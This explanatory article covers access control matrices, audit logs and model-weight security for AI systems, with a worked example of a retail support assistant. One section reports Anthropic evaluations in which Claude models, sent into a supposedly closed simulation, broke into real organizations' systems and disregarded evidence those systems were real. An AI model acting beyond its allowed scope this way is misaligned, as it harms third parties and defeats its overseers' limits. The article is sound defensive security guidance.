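# Access control matrices and audit logs for AI systems: what a security reviewer checks

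## The parts of an AI system, the access matrix and the audit log

An access control matrix is a table of permissions for a computer system. Each row represents a person or program that can act on the system, each column represents a part of the system that needs protection, and each cell lists the actions that the person or program may perform on that part. An audit log records what people and programs actually did. Neither idea began with AI. In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) described the matrix for the shared computers of the time.

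An internal or external security reviewer uses an AI system's access matrix and audit log much as they would for any other system. The reviewer works out who should be able to do what, finds out who actually can, and checks whether the log would show it. But an AI system has parts that a file server lacks, and AI agents (models that call other programs and act through them) don't fit neatly into the matrix.

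### The components

Suppose a company has an assistant that answers employees' questions about company documents. Each question goes to the serving endpoint, a network address. Software there puts the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, before the question and adds passages from an index of company documents. The model computes an answer using its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and may call a tool along the way, for instance to book a meeting. The endpoint, system prompt, index, model weights and tools, along with several things employees never see, are components, meaning parts of the system to which the company can grant or refuse access separately.

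| Component | What it is | Harm from improper access |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The files of learned numbers that make up the model | A thief can run the model anywhere, without the owner's safeguards |
| Serving endpoint | The address to which programs send requests for the model | Strangers use the model at the owner's expense, or flood it until real users get no answer |
| System prompt and settings | The standing instructions, plus choices such as the model version and the filters | One edit changes every later answer, or turns a filter off |
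| Retrieval index | A searchable store of documents that supplies passages to the model | Employees see files they have no right to, or someone plants false text that the model repeats |
| Tools | Programs the model can call, for instance to send an email | Someone who can steer the model acts on other systems through it |
| Keys | Secret strings with which programs identify themselves to each other | Whoever holds a key acts in its owner's name, and the log shows the owner |
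| Deployment pipeline | The automated steps that put a new model, prompt or piece of code into service | An intruder ships a change to other components by the normal route |
| Log configuration | The settings that determine which events the system records | Someone switches recording off and then acts |
| Log store | The place that holds the records | Someone deletes the evidence, or reads users' private messages in it |

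Lampson wrote that one user can harm another by changing their data, by reading or copying it, or by degrading the service they get. Most of the right-hand column falls under one of those headings. He also considered a proprietary program that customers can call but cannot read, which matches a hosted AI model almost exactly. His example was a compiler whose owner charges by the number of statements compiled, much as a company might charge for a model by the amount of text processed. The weights and the endpoint need separate columns because a customer should be able to call the endpoint as often as they have paid for, but never read the weights.

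The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists model weights, configuration settings, and training and test data as examples of components. (A September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI.) A company that only rents a model, and doesn't train or fine-tune one, can usually leave the training data column out of its access matrix.

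### The matrix

Lampson called the rows "domains" and the columns "objects". The more common word for a row is now "subject", which covers anything that acts: a person, a service account (an account that belongs to a program), a pipeline or an AI agent. The objects here are the components. M[s,o] is the set of rights that subject s holds over object o. When s asks to perform action r on o, the system should allow it only if r is in M[s,o].

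Here is a small invented example.

| | Model weights | System prompt | Log store |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineer** | | read, write | |
| **Deployment pipeline** | read | read | append |
| **Auditor** | | read | read |

So M[engineer, system prompt] = {read, write}, while M[engineer, model weights] is empty. An empty cell means no access, a rule known as deny by default. *Access Controls*, a page in the AI security guide from the research organization RAND, includes this rule among the recommendations it takes from the Open Web Application Security Project.

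A row of the matrix is a capability list. The pipeline's row contains everything the pipeline can do: read the weights, read the system prompt and append to the log store. A column is an access control list. The log store's column shows that the pipeline can add records, the auditor can read them, and no subject in the table can delete them.

Real systems rarely store the whole access matrix, because most of its cells are empty, and Lampson already thought it impractical to keep them all. A storage service typically holds an access control list for the folder containing the weights, and other components hold their own lists. A secret key works rather like an entry in a capability list, since the program that presents it gets access. However, anyone who sees a key can copy it, whereas nobody could forge Lampson's capabilities. A reviewer can quickly see who can read the weights by checking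 the folder's access control list. Finding everything that one service account can reach takes longer, because the reviewer has to check the lists of every component and can easily miss one.

Some rights let a subject change the matrix itself. In Lampson's scheme, a subject with the right "owner" over an object can add any right over that object to any row, including its own. A subject can also pass on a right it holds if that right is marked with a copy flag. An engineer who has "owner" but not "write" on the system prompt can therefore grant themselves "write", and a reviewer who searches the settings only for "write" will miss this.

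Nobody fills in thousands of cells by hand. RAND, following the identity-management company Permit, describes several ways of generating them:

- **Roles.** An administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as prompt editor, and then assigns people to it. The rows of all prompt editors come out alike.
- **Attributes.** The system works out the cell at the moment of the request, from facts about the user, the resource or the environment. A passage in the retrieval index might be readable only if the document's department matches the employee's.
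- **Relationships.** Access follows from a link between a particular identity and a particular resource. A manager might be able to read the files of the people who report to them.

For each role, the reviewer can check a list of what it permits and a list of who has it. An attribute rule has no such lists, so the reviewer has to read the rule and test it on some requests that should pass and some that should fail.

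The main principle for filling in the cells is least privilege, which means giving each subject only the permissions its task needs. NIST (2026) applied this to AI in a draft outline that asks for the minimum access rights for users, services, models and pipelines, so the model gets its own row. The outline covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts machine failures, and NIST plans separate volumes for generative AI and agents. Because needs change, NIST's general catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), includes a periodic review of whether each privilege is still necessary. It also includes separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive action so that no one subject can complete it alone. For example, NIST says that the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit functions.

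Agents complicate this scheme because they usually act for somebody else. Suppose the company assistant runs under a service account that can read every personnel file, and an employee who may read none of them asks it for a colleague's salary. If the system checks only the assistant's row, the request passes. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that existing permission software typically checks only the most recent caller. Tallam proposes giving an agent the intersection of the rights along the chain of people and programs that delegated the task. In the matrix, this is M[employee, file] ∩ M[assistant, file], which is empty here, so the system should refuse the request.

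Tallam also points out that a series of permitted actions can add up to something nobody authorized. An agent may have permission to read a confidential file and permission to send email outside the company. Both cells in the matrix are correct, but the agent can leak the file by reading it and then emailing it. The basic matrix does not record what a subject has already done, so a reviewer needs a record of the actions in order to see the leak, with their sequence preserved. Tallam has tested only the core of her proposed system, not a full deployment with live agents, but this observation does not depend on her system working.

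### The audit record

NIST asks in control AU-3 of SP 800-53 that an audit record establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source and outcome, and the identity of the people, subjects or objects involved. Below is an invented record of an engineer who tries to copy the weights and fails, with a note on each entry.

| AU-3 content | Entry in the record | Note |
|---|---|---|
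| Type of event | Read file | "Request processed" would be too vague to compare with a cell of the matrix |
| Time | 2026-11-12 14:03:22 UTC | A stated time zone lets the reviewer line this record up with records from other systems |
| Place | Storage server weights-1 | The component on which the event happened |
| Source | 10.4.2.19, an office laptop | The address from which the request came |
| Outcome | Denied | Without this entry a failed attempt looks just like a theft |
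| Identity | Engineer m.ruiz; file assistant-v7 | Gives the row and the column of the matrix |

Interpretations of "where" and "source" differ. NIST's commentary on AU-3 matches network addresses to "where" and user or process identifiers to "source". *Content of Audit Records*, the version of the control from McLennan Community College in Texas, treats the software or hardware component as "where" and the network address as "source". The table above follows the college's reading. The choice of label matters little as long as the record includes the component, the address and the account.

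Identity is the entry that most often needs further checking. If five engineers share one administrator account, the record will show the account but not which engineer used it. NIST lists the individual identities behind group accounts among the extra information that an organization may decide to record. A name added by the system is also much stronger evidence than a user name that the calling program fills in for itself. In a system Lampson imagined, a program named 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45, 9, and the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45, 9. The system adds the first number, and the sender cannot alter it.

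An audit log differs in purpose from a debugging log, which developers keep in order to find faults. A debugging line might read "index timed out after 30 seconds, retrying". That is useful to the developer who has to fix the index, but it contains no person and no permission, and developers may reasonably change the format, keep one line in a hundred or delete the lot after a week. An audit log has to stand up as evidence for someone who was not there. Tallam makes the point about agents in particular: in her design, audit means producing evidence for auditors, regulators and incident responders, and tagging ordinary logs for compliance does not achieve that. NIST's controls have the same purpose. An organization has to choose which types of event to record, give a reason why they are enough to investigate an incident afterwards, keep the records for a set period, and protect them from unauthorized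 change. (The particular events an AI system should record are a longer matter, and a 2026 design from Brown University has a full list.)

An AI product can have enormous debugging logs, with the full text of every conversation, and still have no usable audit log. Storing the full text is also a privacy risk. NIST warns that audit records can expose personal information, especially when they include what users typed, which makes up most of a chatbot's data.

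A single record is seldom complete, because one question to the company assistant may leave traces at the endpoint, in the retrieval index and in a calendar tool. An audit trail links records from several sources so that a reader can reconstruct the sequence of events. This requires synchronized clocks, and NIST asks the organization to state how large a difference between time stamps it will tolerate.

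An audit trail often identifies the requester less precisely once a request passes from one company to another. NIST notes that the first system commonly records who made the request, while later systems record only that it came from an authorized user. A company that rents its model is likely to have this problem, because the model provider sees the company's service account, and only the company's own records connect the call to an employee.

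### Gathering the evidence

A reviewer has to distinguish three versions of the matrix. Documented access is what the company's policy allows, configured access is what the system's settings allow, and used access is what somebody has exercised, according to the logs. In a well-run system, configured access matches documented access and used access falls inside both.

*Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) is a NIST guide to checking outside organizations that hold sensitive government information. It lists three assessment methods: examine, interview and test. Examining means reading and analyzing documents, settings and records. In the guide's example on privileged accounts, which have administrator powers, the suggested material includes the access control policy, the configuration settings and the audit records. From these,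 a reviewer can see what access is documented, configured and used, respectively.

Interviews can uncover accounts and practices that nobody documented. An administrator may mention an emergency account that appears in no policy, or explain that the team lends out a key on weekends. The reviewer must then look for that account or key in the settings and the log, because an interview alone shows only what someone believes or is willing to admit.

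A reviewer tests a system by running part of it under specified conditions and comparing the result with what should happen. For access and logging, the most convenient test is a test action, a harmless action performed to see whether the expected record appears. In the small matrix above, the engineer's cell for model weights is empty. The reviewer puts a dummy file in the folder with the weights, signs in to a test account with the engineer's permissions, and tries to read the file. The system should refuse, and a record with all the AU-3 contents should reach the log store. If the system refuses but no record appears, the permission is correct but logging is broken, so a real attempt would go unnoticed. If the system allows the read and logs it, only the permission needs fixing.

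Comparing the matrix with the log can also reveal faults in either one, without any test. Suppose the log shows that an engineer read the weights last March, though the matrix doesn't allow it. Either the settings were looser than the policy, or someone got around them, or the engineer had an exception that nobody entered in the matrix. If the matrix gives the pipeline the right to read the weights but the log shows no such read for a whole year, the pipeline may not need the right, and least privilege would then mean removing it. Or the system may not log reads at all. NIST expressly allows organizations to have the capability to log every file access but leave it switched off because of the burden on performance. A test read shows within a few minutes whether the system logs reads.

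A test action checks only one route at one moment. The engineer's account may have no access to the storage folder but still reach the weights through a backup copy, and a refusal in November is poor evidence that the account was blocked in March. To judge a whole year, the reviewer has to sample the year's records, as auditors do. Sometimes those records no longer exist. Under Ross and Pillitteri's scheme, an assessor who cannot get enough information can record the requirement as "other than satisfied", so a missing log does not count in the company's favor.

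All of this assumes that the log is accurate and complete, which depends on who has access under two columns of the matrix, log configuration and log store. NIST warns that privileged users whose own actions are audited can stop the recording or alter the records. It therefore proposes letting only a subset of privileged users manage logging, and keeping the records on a physically different system, so that someone who breaks into the audited system does not get the records as well. It makes sense to check those two columns first. If the engineer who edits the system prompt can also delete log records, a log that shows no suspicious edits for a year is weak evidence that there were none.

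## Building an access matrix for a customer-support assistant

Suppose a retailer has an assistant on its website that answers customers' questions about their orders and can request refunds for them. The retailer fine-tuned the model, meaning it trained an existing model further on its old support conversations. A provider hosts the fine-tuned model, so the weights are on the provider's computers and nobody at the retailer can download them. The retailer asks a reviewer to find out who can do what to the system. The example and its numbers are invented, but a reviewer would take the same steps with a real system.

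### Components and subjects

The reviewer starts with a list of components. An architecture diagram is a reasonable first source, but it may be out of date, so the reviewer compares it with the cloud account's own list of resources. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends a similar check for companies that build models. Under its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the auditor gets a complete inventory of the models the company developed or changed and compares it with training logs and deployment pipelines. Without this comparison, the review would miss any model that is running but not in the inventory.

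The retailer's list has eight components: the endpoint, the fine-tuned model, the system prompt, the retrieval index (which holds help articles and the returns policy), the refund tool, the keys, the log configuration and the log store. The refund tool pays small refunds immediately and holds larger ones until a support lead approves them. A full matrix would need at least two more columns, for the training conversations and the permission settings. This table omits them for readability, though the permission settings will matter later.

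The matrix has eight subjects. Six are kinds of people: customers, support leads, prompt engineers (who write the system prompt), ML engineers (who fine-tune the model), platform administrators (who run the cloud account) and security analysts. The other two are programs: the serving account the assistant runs under and the deployment pipeline.

Accounts used by programs are easy to overlook because they don't appear in personnel records. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, meant for companies that build applications on top of a model, tells auditors to check that the inventory of identities includes non-human accounts. The inventory should also show which accounts are inactive or have no owner. A company can compare its human accounts with those records, but for a service account the reviewer needs the name of the person responsible for it.

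### Documented access

The reviewer fills in the documented access from the security policy, the role descriptions and any approved exceptions. Each entry is an action, because "access" alone would not distinguish someone who can read the system prompt from someone who can rewrite it. An asterisk marks emergency access.

| | Endpoint | Fine-tuned model | System prompt | Retrieval index | Refund tool | Keys | Log configuration | Log store |
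|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Customer** | call | | | | | | | |
| **Support lead** | | | approve | edit | approve | | | |
| **Prompt engineer** | | | edit | | | | | |
| **ML engineer** | | train | | read | | | | |
| **Platform administrator** | switch off* | | | | | create, revoke | | |
| **Security analyst** | | | | | | revoke* | change | read |
| **Serving account** | | call | read | read | request | read | | append |
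| **Deployment pipeline** | | deploy | publish | | | | | |

Twenty of the 64 cells are filled. A new system prompt involves three rows: a prompt engineer edits a draft, a support lead approves it, and the pipeline publishes it. No subject can delete records from the log store, because the records expire automatically after a year.

The entry "request" under the refund tool omits a condition. The serving account may request a refund only for an order that belongs to the customer in the conversation, which is the intersection of rights that Tallam proposes for agents. To test this, the reviewer can sign in as one test customer and ask for a refund on another customer's order.

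### Configured access

To find the configured access, the reviewer exports the permissions from the cloud account. A subject's rights in a single cell can come from a policy on its own role, a group, a list attached to the component, or a grant on a folder or project that contains the component. The reviewer combines the rights from all these sources and removes any that an explicit denial blocks.

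The export contains all 20 documented cells and six undocumented ones. Two of the six come from an inherited grant. The ML engineers' group can read everything in one storage project, which was reasonable when the project held only the retrieval index. Later the retailer moved the system prompt and the log store into the same project, and the ML engineers inherited the right to read both. Nobody edited a permission, so a record of permission changes would not show the new access.

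Two more come from a wildcard, a symbol that stands for any name. The platform administrators' policy allows `logging:*`, which means every action in the logging service, so they can change the log configuration and read or delete the records. The wildcard will also cover any action the cloud provider adds later. A reviewer who searches the policies for "delete" won't find this grant.

The last two are ordinary direct grants. Last spring, somebody gave the prompt engineers permission to read the log store. The pipeline can read the keys because the retailer copied the pipeline's policy from a template.

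Counting filled cells can miss extra rights. If the policy gives a subject "read" on a component while the settings give it "read" and "write", the cell is filled either way and the count stays the same. In this example, all the extra rights are in cells that the policy leaves empty, but a real comparison has to check each right separately.

### Used access

The reviewer takes the last 90 days of logs and assigns every successful action to its cell in the matrix. Refused attempts are also worth checking, but they don't count as used access. The actions fall into 15 cells, 14 of which are documented. The undocumented one is the prompt engineers' access to the log store, which they read on most working days. In an interview, they explain that they read customers' conversations to find out where the prompt fails.

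Before concluding that the ML engineers don't use their access to the retrieval index, the reviewer runs a test action to confirm that the system logs reads of the index. The 90-day period also matters, because a subject that acts once a year will look idle in three of the year's four quarters.

### The comparison

Let D, C and U be the sets of documented, configured and used cells. In this example D and U both lie entirely inside C, so the reviewer can simply subtract:

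- C without D has 26 − 20 = 6 cells. Somebody has to explain why they exist.
- C without U has 26 − 15 = 11 cells. These are candidates for removal.

If a right is documented but missing from the configuration, either someone can't do their job or the policy is out of date. If a right was used but is missing from the configuration, the subject may have lost it during the 90 days or may have found a way around the settings.

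Five cells appear in both lists, so the reviewer has 12 cells to settle with the retailer.

| Subject | Component and right | Documented | Used | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt engineer | Log store: read | no | yes | Keep, with customers' names and addresses masked, and add to the policy |
| ML engineer | System prompt: read | no | no | Remove |
| ML engineer | Log store: read | no | no | Remove |
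| Platform administrator | Log configuration: change | no | no | Remove |
| Platform administrator | Log store: read, delete | no | no | Remove |
| Deployment pipeline | Keys: read | no | no | Remove |
| ML engineer | Retrieval index: read | yes | no | Remove, and take out of the policy |
| ML engineer | Fine-tuned model: train | yes | no | Grant for each training job only |
| Deployment pipeline | Fine-tuned model: deploy | yes | no | Keep, since no new version was due |
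| Platform administrator | Endpoint: switch off | yes | no | Keep for emergencies |
| Security analyst | Keys: revoke | yes | no | Keep for emergencies |
| Security analyst | Log configuration: change | yes | no | Keep |

The ML engineers' three "read" cells come from a single grant on the storage project, so the retailer can clear them with one change. The policy then has 20 cells again, though not quite the same 20. The settings usually allow only 19 of them, because the right to train the model exists only while a training job is running.

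Six of the 11 unused cells are removed, and the other five stay in some form. Lack of use is a poor reason to remove emergency access in particular. If a key leaks on a Sunday, the security analyst has to revoke it immediately, even if no key leaked in the past quarter. But an emergency right also attracts intruders, because it is powerful and nobody expects to see it in use. The retailer can set an alert for every use and hold occasional drills, which also show that the right still works and leave a record in the log.

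Time limits work better for the right to train models. The ML engineers know weeks ahead when they'll train a model, so they lose little by asking for the right each time. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that temporary privileged access ends automatically after a set period.

### A real gap between documented and configured access

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found a much larger gap in its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into the computers of fictional companies. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the test environment knew. In three cases a model got into the systems of real organizations.

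So documented access was a closed simulation, configured access was the open internet, and Anthropic found the evidence of used access only when it searched the test records in July. That search covered 141,006 test runs but left out a set of transcripts in which Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which it reported in September. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further case of similar severity. The retailer's reviewer runs the same risk with the 90 days of logs, because the reviewer can't mark any cells as used from a log source that is missing from the export.

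Anyone could have found the gap beforehand by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. The company now wants testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to phrase limits as instructions to the model ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

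The configuration's share of the blame is less clear than it first seemed. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents more an operational failure than a model failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, disregarding evidence that the systems were real. It still believed that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

The retailer's matrix has no column for the internet or the retailer's other systems, so the reviewer should check what the serving account can reach beyond the eight components, for instance by using the account to try to connect to the payroll system.

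### Dangerous combinations

Two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous when one person holds both. In the matrix, prompt engineers edit the system prompt and support leads approve it, so no role can do both. But the list of role holders shows that one prompt engineer also holds the support lead role, because they have been standing in for a lead on leave. That person can approve their own edits. The matrix doesn't show this because it lists roles rather than people. The reviewer has to combine the rows for every role a person holds and look for forbidden pairs in the result. The Cloud Security Alliance has a matching item for auditors, which says that no individual should accumulate privileged roles that the company meant to keep apart, unless someone has explicitly accepted the risk.

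The platform administrators' two undocumented cells form another such pair. An administrator could turn recording off, do something improper, turn recording back on and delete any remaining records. This would be harder with only one of the two rights. An administrator who could change the log settings but not delete records would leave a record of the change, as long as the system writes it before recording stops.

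Under the same guidelines, auditors should check that privileged roles separate access to data, cryptographic keys and logging. On a strict reading, the retailer's policy fails this check because a security analyst can both revoke keys and change the log configuration. The retailer could reasonably argue that revoking a key lets an analyst interrupt the service, but not read customers' data or act in another account's name. The guidelines allow exceptions if the company documents the reason, accepts the risk and sets an expiry date.

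A less obvious risk comes from two rights that the model connects. Support leads edit the help articles in the retrieval index and also approve large refunds. A dishonest lead could add an article promising a full refund for any parcel that arrives a day late, wait for the assistant to request refunds on that basis, and approve them for friends. A search for subjects who can both write and approve the same thing would miss this combination, because the two rights are in different columns and look unrelated. One remedy is to have someone other than the support leads approve changes to refund articles.

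### How far rights can spread

All of this describes the matrix on the day of the export. Platform administrators assign roles, so an administrator who loses the right to delete logs can restore it the next day. Knowing every matrix that could develop from today's would be useful, but Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no general procedure can determine them all.

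They describe a system as an access matrix plus a list of commands that change it. Each command can first test whether certain rights are in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a series of basic operations, of which there are six: enter a right into a cell, delete a right, create or destroy a subject, and create or destroy an object. For example, this command lets the owner of a file give someone else permission to read it:

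```
command GIVE_READ(owner, friend, file)
  if own is in M[owner, file]
  then enter read into M[friend, file]
```

A command "leaks" a right if it enters the right into a cell that did not already contain it. A leak need not be bad, since any useful system lets people share things. The matrix is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands, however long, leaks that right. Harrison and colleagues suggest deleting the trusted subjects before testing for safety, to check whether rights can spread without their help. If the platform administrators stay in the retailer's matrix, it is trivially unsafe, because they can give anyone any right.

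The proof uses an access matrix to simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Harrison and colleagues represent each square of the tape as a subject, and the symbol on that square as a right the subject holds over itself. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. Each subject "owns" the next, which keeps the squares in order. Every move of the machine becomes a command that deletes some rights and enters others, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject. The right that stands for the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. A procedure that could decide safety for every access matrix could therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine will reach its final state, which has long been known to be impossible.

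Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, showed that it is also undecidable whether a particular subject can ever obtain a particular right over a particular object, which is the form of the question a reviewer would probably ask.

Several restricted models escape the result, at a price:

- **One operation per command.** Safety is then decidable. Tripunitara and Li found an error in the original proof, which wrongly assumed that deletions don't matter, but their corrected proof supports the same conclusion. The model is unrealistic, since even creating a file and making its creator the owner takes two operations.
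- **No new subjects or objects.** The number of possible matrices is then finite, so a procedure exists, but it may be hopelessly slow. With ten possible rights in each of the retailer's 64 cells there are 2^640 matrices, a number with 193 digits. Harrison and colleagues proved that this version of the problem is complete for polynomial space, which probably means that the time needed grows exponentially.
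- **A fixed set of simple rules.** The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* cites a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in 1976, in which the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the system. In this system, known as the take-grant model, a subject with a "take" right over another can acquire the other's rights, and a subject with a "grant" right can pass on its own.

Forbidding the removal of rights does not make the safety problem decidable. Purdue University's lecture slides, *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, list systems that can add rights but not remove them as an undecidable case.

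The take-grant model is a good way to think about keys. Reading a key is in effect a "take" right, because whoever holds an account's key can do whatever that account can do. The pipeline's cell under the refund tool is empty, but the pipeline can read the keys, including the serving account's, and the serving account can request refunds. An intruder who controls the pipeline could therefore reach the refund tool in two steps, and a reviewer who checks only the refund tool's column would miss this. Of the six undocumented cells, the pipeline's access to the keys may be the most urgent to remove, even though nobody has used it.

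Harrison and colleagues say explicitly that, despite their 1976 result, a particular system may still have an answer, and the retailer has one if it lets only a few subjects grant rights. Suppose that only platform administrators can assign roles or create keys, and that only the serving account can read a key, because it needs its own. With the administrators removed from the matrix, no remaining subject can add a right to any cell, so no right can leak. The reviewer can then concentrate on the administrators, asking that a second person approve each role assignment and checking the record of every assignment made during the year. The reviewer needs that record, and a record of components moved between projects, because the one-day export alone shows little about the other 364 days.

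### Published guidance: NIST's overlay and the AI Controls Matrix

NIST's work on AI uses control overlays, which are selections of controls from its general catalogue, SP 800-53, adapted to one kind of system. NIST's January 2026 outline has draft text for 11 controls. AC-06, least privilege, is the most relevant to the matrix and applies at every stage of a model's life. The draft text also suggests that organizations consider giving training pipelines, inference services (the programs that run a model) and monitoring agents unique identities, and limiting each service account to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

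The retailer's matrix shows why shared identities are a problem. If the pipeline used the serving account, their rows would merge, and the assistant that talks to customers would also have the right to publish system prompts. A customer who manipulated the assistant might then get it to rewrite its own instructions.

The outline names 48 more controls that NIST may include but has no AI-specific text for them. They include access enforcement (AC-03), event logging (AU-02), audit record review (AU-06), configuration change control (CM-03), access restrictions for change (CM-05) and configuration settings (CM-06). The retailer still has to keep logs, because NIST assumes that an organization using the overlay already has the standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems, and the general wording in SP 800-53 still applies. The outline lacks advice on particulars, such as whether a change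 to the system prompt counts as a configuration change. It does warn that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a predictive model's behavior, which suggests that a prompt change should count.

A reviewer of the retailer's assistant will have to wait for the volume on generative AI, and perhaps also for the one on agents, because the assistant can request refunds. NIST planned to publish drafts of the introductory volume and the volume on predictive AI by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), following the executive order on terminology. Earlier documents keep their old titles. When the project was renamed, the newest overlay text on its page was still the January outline.

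The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is further along. Despite its name, it is a catalogue of things an organization should do, not a table with subjects as rows and components as columns. According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), it contains 247 control objectives in 18 domains and comes with a questionnaire of 320 questions. It has separate guidance for different roles, including model providers, application providers and customers. The retailer is an application provider, because it builds a product for end users on somebody else's model. *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) would help it set up the controls, and the auditing guidelines would help the reviewer check them.

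| Topic | NIST, January 2026 outline | Cloud Security Alliance, auditing guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Machine identities | Consider unique, unshared identities for pipelines and services | Check for an inventory that includes non-human accounts |
| Least privilege | Minimum rights for users, services, models and pipelines | Check that rights match job duties, that only people with a business need can see system prompts or weights, and that agents have only the tools they need |
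| Review of access | Expects rights to change over the model's life, but sets no interval | At least once a year, and after significant changes |
| Separation of duties | No tailored text | Separate those who grant access from those who approve it, and keep data, keys and logging apart |
| Logs | Names the controls only | Check that denied attempts appear in the logs, and that records are append-only where feasible |

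The Alliance's guidelines are the more useful of the two for a company that needs something to work with today. Their weakness is that many items are about whether a policy or procedure exists. An auditor who only read the retailer's least-privilege policy and interviewed two managers would have found none of the six undocumented cells. The guidelines also call for checks on enforcement, but they don't explain how to trace an inherited grant or a wildcard.

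Neither document covers what happens inside the provider that hosts the fine-tuned model. The retailer's matrix has no row for the provider's engineers, who may be able to copy the weights. For that access, the retailer depends on the provider's own controls and whatever audit reports the provider will share.

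## Access to model weights at AI developers

The retailer has to rely on what its provider says about who can copy the fine-tuned model, but a reviewer inside an AI developer can examine that access directly. The weights need particular care because a company cannot undo their theft the way it can restore an altered system prompt or cancel a stolen key. The thief can keep running the weights on their own computers and make more copies.

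Unauthorized use of a model is easier to end than theft of its weights. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that members of an online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that only selected organizations were allowed to use. They reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. This kind of access ends when the company cancels the credentials, and it belongs under the endpoint in the access control matrix, not under the weights.

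### Five rights over the same file

For the weights, even "read and write" is too coarse an entry. At least five rights deserve separate ones.

| Right | What the subject can do | Who might hold it | Result of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Obtain the numbers themselves | A few researchers | The subject has what a thief needs, but still has to get it out |
| Copy | Store another set inside the company | Backup service | A second set exists, perhaps with looser permissions |
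| Load | Start the model on a machine that answers requests | Serving account | Someone runs the model internally without its usual filters |
| Modify | Train the model further or replace the file | Training pipeline | The model's behavior changes, until the company restores a clean copy |
| Export | Send the weights outside the developer's control | Release pipeline, after approval | The developer can't get them back |

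These rights overlap in practice. A program must read the weights to load them, so "load" is weaker than "read" only if people can't access the program's memory. An engineer who is allowed to start the model but not to open the weights file can still get the weights if they can log in to the serving machine as an administrator or change the serving software.

A copy of the weights is a new object with its own access control list, and it may inherit permissions from the folder it is saved in, as the retailer's log store did. RAND relays advice to validate permissions on every request, but a serving machine typically requests the weights once and then keeps them in memory. The model may therefore still be running a month after the serving account loses the right to load them.

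### RAND's security levels and current guidance

How tightly a developer should secure its model weights depends on which attackers it wants to keep out. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a system at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
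| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state hacking organizations, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The same organizations, in their top-priority operations |

The 2024 report also urged developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access.

RAND's current guidance, *Baseline Security Controls*, covers all types of AI systems and lists controls instead of ranking attackers. It recommends least privilege, role-based permissions, and limits on who can start or change a training run. It also recommends a secure enclave, a protected area for data during processing, which would help keep permission to load the weights separate from permission to read them. Finally, it recommends dividing the network to isolate sensitive infrastructure.

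Log backups should go to storage that nobody can alter. RAND wants cameras and entry logs at the buildings that house the computers, with records kept for 90 days. It also wants companies to track discarded hardware until they destroy it, since an old drive may still contain weights.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is a fairly detailed public account of the company's controls. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a set of safeguards that Anthropic adopted as a precaution in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. The security half is meant to protect the weights and includes more than 100 new controls, two of which directly concern the access control matrix.

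Two-party authorization is one way to control access to model weights. An employee who needs the weights signs in with a physical security key and gives a reason. A second person has to approve the request when it is made, and the permission later expires automatically. Most of the time, therefore, the employee's cell in the access control matrix contains only a right to request access. An intruder who takes over one account doesn't get the weights with it, and a reviewer should be able to compare the named requester, reason and time window for each approval with the log.

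The other control limits how fast data can leave the environments where the weights are stored. It works because the file is large. In an invented example, a model has a trillion weights at two bytes each, which makes 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Copying the file out would take 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the security team time to notice and block the transfer. A thief who compressed the weights from 16 bits each to four could cut the slower transfer to under five days. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected them to become low enough only over time.

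The same limit does little for small files. A thousand documents of one megabyte each would pass through it in about 13 minutes.

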